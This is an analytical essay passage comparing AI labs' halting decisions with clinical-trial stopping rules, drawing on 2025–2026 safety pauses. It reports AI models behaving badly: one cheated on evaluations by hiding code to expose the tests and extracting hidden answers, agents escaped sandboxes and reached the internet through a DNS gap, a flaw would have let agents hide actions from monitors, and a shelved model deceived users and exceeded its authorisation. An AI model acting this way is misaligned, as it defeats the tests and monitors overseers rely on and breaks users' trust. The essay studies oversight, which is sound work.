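Biotrial objected that the hospital had a duty to keep it informed, and that at eight o'clock nobody had established what was wrong with the man or whether the drug had caused it. After the inspectors published their findings, the company said it had "always strictly respected" the approved protocol, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016).

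The company was right that the cause was still uncertain, but that was a reason to wait. The inspectors' main complaint doesn't depend on knowing that someone later died. Biotrial's own doctor had suspected the drug the evening before, and a phone call would have delayed the doses by about an hour.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

AI companies have sometimes applied stronger safeguards when they were unsure whether a model needed them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for this one, so it applied the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models with that capability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out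 tasks, as having reached its High capability level, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Testers normally ask whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, but under a "cannot rule out" rule they ask whether it shows that the model hasn't. A model triggers this rule if any part of the range of plausible values lies above the threshold, whereas the usual rule requires the whole range to lie above it.

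In 2025, the two companies released both systems with extra protections and halted nothing. Adding protections was much less disruptive than stopping would have been. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could pose a High risk. Applying the same reasoning at the Critical level would be far more disruptive, because doubt about a model such as Astra may mean stopping development.

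### A scoring rule chosen beforehand

Another way to settle doubt is to decide how to score ambiguous results before seeing them. METR (2026) needed such a rule when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

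The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table applies two imaginary limits, 24 and 100 hours, to the results.

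| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Best estimate above 24 hours? | Can testers rule out 24 hours? | Can testers rule out 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No | Yes |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | No | No |

If the limit were 24 hours and applied to the best estimate, whether the developer had to stop would depend on the scoring method. If the developer also had to stop whenever testers couldn't rule out 24 hours, it would have to stop under all three methods. Even with this added rule, the scoring method would still matter if the limit were 100 hours.

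METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. It had settled on that rule before this test, so it didn't choose the rule to get a convenient number. But it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion is sensible, but it required the kind of judgement that the scoring rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

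The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. For a danger threshold, it understates capability, because a model that can break into its own test has shown considerable skill. A halting criterion could measure capability by the highest of the three scores and separately count each act of cheating as an unauthorised action.

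Some doubts cannot be resolved by any scoring rule. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since this suggests that the company would also detect worse misbehavior. METR says it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether that had happened.

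### Making the developer prove its case

Under an ordinary halting criterion, the developer continues scaling unless someone shows that a limiting event has occurred, so it can continue when the evidence is unclear. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and the developer does not scale further if its argument fails.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its leaders propose common capability limits that would put the same burden on every developer, but OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

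The research organisation Apollo Research is examining four claims at OpenAI that show what a developer might have to establish: that training did not reward the model for subverting its controls, that determined testing does not provoke it to do so, that it has not tried to do so during use inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. These claims depend on each other. If monitors can't detect such reasoning, a clean record inside the company is much weaker evidence. A reviewer should therefore start with detection, whatever order the developer presents the claims in.

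Shifting the burden to the developer also gives it a reason to pay for better tests, since doubt now holds it up, while being allowed to continue until someone proves harm would discourage it from looking too hard. But the people writing the argument want it to succeed, and a company could get into the habit of approving its own paperwork. The heart trial avoids this by letting its investigators carry on while reactions stay below the limit, but requiring them to convince regulators after a halt.

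### How sure is sure enough?

All three approaches leave open how much doubt should be enough to stop. A simple rule from decision theory gives an answer. Let q be the probability that an event is truly limiting, meaning that continuing would lead to serious harm. Let C be the loss from a needless halt, and L the loss from wrongly continuing.

A halt is needless with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q)C. The expected cost of continuing is qL. Halting is better when

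qL > (1 − q)C, which rearranges to q > C / (C + L).

If L is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the developer should stop even if there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong.

But if an AI agent damages hospitals or power grids, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer. A developer that bears only a tenth of L compares C with 5C, so its threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The table adds two more judges.

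| Judge | Share of C | Share of L | Halts when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | All | All | 2% |
| A developer that bears a tenth of the loss | All | 1/10 | 17% |
| A developer that bears a hundredth of the loss | All | 1/100 | 67% |
| An official whom people blame only for disasters | 1/10 | All | 0.2% |

Suppose everyone agrees that q is 10%. Society's expected loss is 5C from continuing and 0.9C from halting, so halting is better. But a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss from continuing expects to lose 0.5C that way, which is less than the 0.9C from halting, so it goes ahead. Executives who are neither reckless nor dishonest, and who read the evidence exactly as an outsider would, can still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

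This is the best argument for taking the final decision away from the developer when q is between about 2% and 17%. Above 17%, this developer would stop anyway. But not every outsider would do better. The official in the last row would halt at a probability of one in 500, and would hold back many useful and harmless systems. A good judge has to care about both halting harmless systems and letting harmful ones continue. Making developers pay for more of the damage they cause would also help. If they paid half of L, their threshold would fall to about 4%.

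The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure q precisely. People are also bad at telling a 1% risk from a 3% one. The rule is most useful when one mistake would do far more harm than the other, as in Rennes. Delaying a dose by an hour would have done almost no harm, while going ahead could have killed several people, so even a small suspicion justified delaying.

The same reasoning supports a short pause before any decision about a long halt. If the loss from a day's pause is a hundredth of C, the threshold for pausing falls to about 0.02%, provided the developer uses the day to find out what happened. Almost any credible report of an agent attacking outsiders would meet that threshold. Similarly, in the HIV vaccine trial, a doubtful event went straight to a board that could recommend a pause until it knew more.

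### Who judges AI companies now

Almost everyone who can halt a frontier model works for its developer or sits on its board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked for the US government's AI standards body, will join it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024 (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024).

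Quartz reported at the time that the committee could approve the risk assessments behind launches, and OpenAI said that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. Altman's departure made the committee more independent of management. But its members still depend on the company for evidence, and they are directors of a foundation that owns a large stake in the company. OpenAI's November account of its process says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear when a review is required.

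Accounts also conflict on whether one team that produces the evidence still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the company's chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision. After making this decision, they had to share it and the evidence behind it with the board and with a trust that appoints some of the directors.

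Outside evaluators have less financial interest in a release but cannot prevent one. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood the review was about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

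In September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI signed agreements for the first four pilots in November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
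| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it selects the employees Apollo can speak to. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

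Critics say this falls well short of the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have no access to the company's internal messages and that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the terms make it easy to hide problems. They have a grievance against the company, but they know how it works, and anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge. Transluce may come closest to examining the decisions themselves, since it hopes to study in 2027 how test results affect releases.

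*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. It places the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that. Several of the authors work for organisations that would do such audits, including three of OpenAI's four assessors, so they have an interest in the proposal. But their observation that developers influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments matches the terms METR and Apollo describe.

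Even with better access, if Apollo found clear evidence of subversion, it could tell OpenAI and eventually the public, but OpenAI's leadership would still decide whether to stop. The stroke trial's board learns of serious events within a day and reviews them under a rule that stops the study if two occur in the first ten patients. An embedded evaluator could have a limited version of this power, such as ordering a pause of a few days while someone from outside the company reviews the evidence.

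### The cost of false alarms

A cautious judge will stop many harmless systems. Suppose a developer scales up in 1,000 steps, 20 of them dangerous, and a precautionary rule flags 19 of the dangerous steps and 40% of the harmless ones. That makes 392 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 22 is genuine.

Although only 4.6% of the alarms are genuine, the rule is still worthwhile under the earlier assumption that L is 50 times C. The false alarms cause losses of 392C, while the genuine ones prevent losses of 950C. The judge who counts every loss has a threshold of 2% and would act on each alarm, but the developer with a threshold of 17% would ignore them all.

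The criticism that precautionary triggers lose their meaning is stronger when a rule flags everything. Halting at all 1,000 steps would incur losses of 980C to prevent losses of 1,000C, which is hardly worth doing. Staff would also stop taking the alarms seriously well before the last one. Testers can seldom prove that a capable model lacks a dangerous ability, so "cannot rule out" may soon apply to every new model, as OpenAI's planning assumption of December 2025 suggests.

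If every frontier model gets the stronger protections, the label "High" no longer distinguishes one model from another. This doesn't matter much for safeguards, because the protections still work. Similarly, hospital staff wear gloves when they handle any patient's blood, because they can't tell who has an infection.

A halt can't become routine in the same way, because a developer that halted for every model couldn't keep developing them. The developer therefore needs to write down beforehand how a precautionary halt would end: which tests would settle the doubt, how long they should take, and who has to accept the results. If the tests are still inconclusive at the deadline, the decision should go to someone who would be harmed by either mistake, or at least someone who wouldn't benefit from either.

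## Have real halts followed criteria set in advance?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least eight occasions on which they stopped or slowed work on a frontier model, or withheld the model, for safety reasons. Each time, the company itself made the decision.

| Halt | What prompted it | Did a published criterion name the trigger? | What stopped | What ended the halt | Could outsiders check? |
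|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model (disclosed in July) | The model worked around its restrictions | No | Use of the model inside OpenAI | New safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's two-week pause (disclosed in August) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerous | Not for the attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and monitoring | No |
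| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | Not for the attack | The run, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes | Parts of development, and the release, for some weeks | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Partly: the threshold is public |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Partly | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Repairs and further testing | Barely |
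| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests showed more deception and overstepping | No | The October release | Nothing yet; OpenAI plans further training | Only that it did not ship |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Its models' attacks on outsiders | No | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | No |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident | No | The start of pretraining, from November to at least January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Only through a stock-market filing |

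Five of these halts followed something a model had done. Anthropic's pretraining delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were largely discretionary. GPT-6 Astra crossed a published threshold, and OpenAI released it with restrictions a few weeks later.

### Halts after an event

OpenAI built a model to work on its own for long periods, and it became known for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's staff then found that the model would get around its restrictions to finish a task. The company took it offline for a time, added safeguards and published an account of what had happened.

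Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for stopping and for its candour. He doubts that the new safeguards solve the problem, because they catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. He thinks a company that keeps patching individual incidents is "sitting on a time bomb".

The Hugging Face attack led to a broader halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release for two weeks. It delayed the largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards,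 much as investigators treat more patients at the current dose before raising it.

No published criterion required OpenAI to stop training if its own agents carried out an attack. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework concern models' capabilities rather than their actions. OpenAI's response was sensible, but it didn't follow a criterion set in advance, as a response to a DLT would.

The halt did lead to a rule, which OpenAI published on 18 August. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule is the closest thing in these eight cases to the text of a DLT definition, because it specifies the event, who judges it, the deadline, and what happens if the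 judges are unsure.

Anthropic's summer pause shows why such a rule is useful. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) describes the two companies as competing to show which takes safety more seriously. Anthropic's view of its guardrails would have mattered less if there had been a published criterion, because anyone could have asked whether the incidents met it.

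### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was looking for information about someone who had written a blog post. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the restrictions on DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

Asking a chatbot for help is a very mild form of escape, and would be grade 2 on the illustrative scale proposed earlier for unauthorised actions. OpenAI still stopped the run, decided never to resume training that model, and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

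OpenAI paused training because the incident disproved a written assumption. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Six days before the incident, Altman had said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. OpenAI had therefore committed itself to the assumption before the run. A mild event justified a broad halt because any other run that relied on the same network restrictions might have had the same gap.

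Of the eight halts, this one comes closest to a DLT.

| Part of a DLT definition | The September incident |
|---|---|
| Event | Access to the live internet |
| Severity | No threshold; any access contradicted the safety case |
| Cause | The agent's own actions, which OpenAI could reconstruct step by step |
| Timing | The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Author | OpenAI, in a safety case that it had not published |
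| Judge | OpenAI's own staff |

The main thing missing is a consequence fixed in advance. A trial protocol specifies what happens after a DLT, whereas OpenAI says it "subsequently decided" on the wider pause. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that the safety case required that pause.

OpenAI had published a rule that applied to the affected run only a month earlier, but its staff did not follow it in time. The run should have stopped automatically and didn't, which led to confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

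Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues found that cancer investigators also depart from their protocols. We know about this lapse only because OpenAI reported it, but it suggests that developers need to rehearse applying a halting criterion. People who have never stopped an expensive training run may hesitate the first time, particularly if they expected software to do it for them.

### What it took to resume

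When OpenAI announced the wider pause, it said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing its systems further. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

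These tests are the best argument for the pause. If OpenAI had fixed only the DNS gap, it would have restarted training with several other ways out still open. That had already happened in July, when agents got back onto the internet shortly after OpenAI rebuilt its package store.

The tests also changed what OpenAI could claim. Before the incident, its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Afterwards, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This claim is weaker, though probably more honest. It doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so more now depends on the monitors.

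The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes.

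OpenAI could resume without anyone else's approval, unlike the investigators in the heart disease trial, who needed regulators' approval to resume after a halt. It wrote the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. An outside evaluator could have confirmed the repairs before the restart, and a few more days would have been a relatively small addition to the 11-day pause.

### A threshold without a lasting halt

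OpenAI had a published criterion for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, "as required by the company's preparedness framework" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI followed its framework in this case, acting before it had a firm finding and while it was still developing the model.

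Further tests removed the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled 20 more recent cases. Astra did well on these too and found two unreported flaws. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In the same document, it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for it to release the model.

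Crossing the threshold therefore led to extra work and a restricted release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had already slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time over safety. It is unclear how much of the delay the threshold itself caused.

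Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, classed the case as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred (*OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, 2026). A DLT counts against raising the dose even if doctors can treat it, whereas the framework lets a developer continue once it has adequate safeguards. That is reasonable for an ability that is also useful for defence, but the decision to continue then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the published threshold doesn't settle.

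OpenAI's evidence included tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. In these tests, models were given very hard or impossible exercises and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. Based on these and other results, the company called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In AISI's simulated attacks, the two models ranked in the opposite order.

| Test, without the usual protections | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
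|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attempts to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed attacks on targets outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. AISI tested an early version of Astra, which usually identified the results it was shown as invented. OpenAI based its test on an incident it was working hard to prevent, so Astra may have learned to avoid that specific situation. Still, whether Astra looked safer than its predecessor depended on who designed the test. A halting criterion that doesn't specify the test lets the developer choose one after seeing how the model performs.

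### Did GPT-6.1 Astra fail a written standard?

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

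OpenAI has not published the cutoff for that bar, though it may well have had internal cutoffs. It has also not published a rate of deception for either model or described the test that decided the matter. It had raised the subject beforehand. On 1 September, it reported testing whether Astra stayed within its authorised scope, and said it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after the Hugging Face attack.

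Jain's account suggests that OpenAI weighed several factors, including the model's benefits, which a count of DLTs ignores. The new model was better at finishing long tasks, which OpenAI had wanted because earlier models sometimes gave up too soon. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Jain also spoke of a "trade-off" between safety and other goals.

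Based on the public evidence, GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard whose subject OpenAI had announced, but nobody outside the company can identify the cutoff. This may seem like a technicality because the decision was cautious. The children's trial of olaratumab let the investigator and sponsor count toxicities that nobody had thought to list, and most people would be glad that OpenAI also used its discretion to be cautious.

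Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI releases one of them without a known cutoff, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard. OpenAI could settle this fairly easily by publishing the results of the shelved and released versions on the same tests. To keep future models from learning the tests, it could give the details to an outside evaluator and publish only the scores.

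### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's pretraining delay differs from the other halts because nothing had gone wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will extend the delay.

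Preventive delays can protect people before an attack occurs, but they differ from a DLT because there is no event to grade, attribute or adjudicate. A trial sponsor that postponed its next cohort to install better monitoring equipment would be acting responsibly, but the delay would not be a response to a toxicity.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about 12% to 23% of a lead of six months to a year.

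These figures probably overstate the effect of the delay, because pretraining is only one way to make a model more capable. In the comparison by Anthropic's chief science officer, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Most of such a gain must come from later training, which Anthropic has not said it will delay. The delay also did not stop products already under way. The blog Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

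The same blog asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see pretraining begin. The blog also found that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told investors there that it had put off pretraining for "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft.

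Tech Trenches treats this as evidence of marketing, because a risk disclosed to investors in October was presented as leadership in November. But the filing is the best confirmation that the delay is real. A false statement in it can lead to legal liability, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. The filing doesn't establish the original date, however, or what would count as ready.

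Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about whether investors saw the delay as free publicity.

### Stopping at a cost

Developers halted work before any rule forced them to, and some of the halts were expensive. In two pauses, OpenAI held back much of its most important training for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when it discovered the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October, though the pauses covered somewhat different work. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a new model.

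OpenAI also says that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". The pause very likely did set OpenAI back, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies also signed a petition for a way to slow development. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He treats such slowdowns as a temporary substitute for common rules, which seems right.

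The same record supports a more critical reading. In each case, the company chose what would trigger the halt, how long it would last and what would end it. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had commercial reasons to look careful as well as to move fast. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked in August whether OpenAI's framework would hold under commercial pressure. The Astra release doesn't answer that, because a company could have published the same announcement whether it had given in to pressure or honestly satisfied itself about its safeguards.

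### What outsiders can verify

A withheld release is easier to check than a pause in training. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not in ChatGPT, though only OpenAI knows how firm the October date was. The public can't see whether a training run has paused. An evaluator inside the company could confirm it from the records of which jobs ran, and METR's pilot at OpenAI, which covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, might come close to this kind of check. Confirming that a run stopped for the stated reason is harder.

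Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without external safety verification. Such an order would cover releases, but most of the halts in the table concerned training or internal use.

A larger problem is that the record contains only halts. To judge a DLT definition, a reader needs the full list of adverse events, including those that didn't stop the trial. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, yet the table lists only three halts at OpenAI that followed the Hugging Face attack or a later event. Many of the incidents may have been trivial, and some came to light only when the company searched its old records. But without a list of each incident's severity and the company's response, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI halted after the worst events or only after those it could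 no longer ignore.
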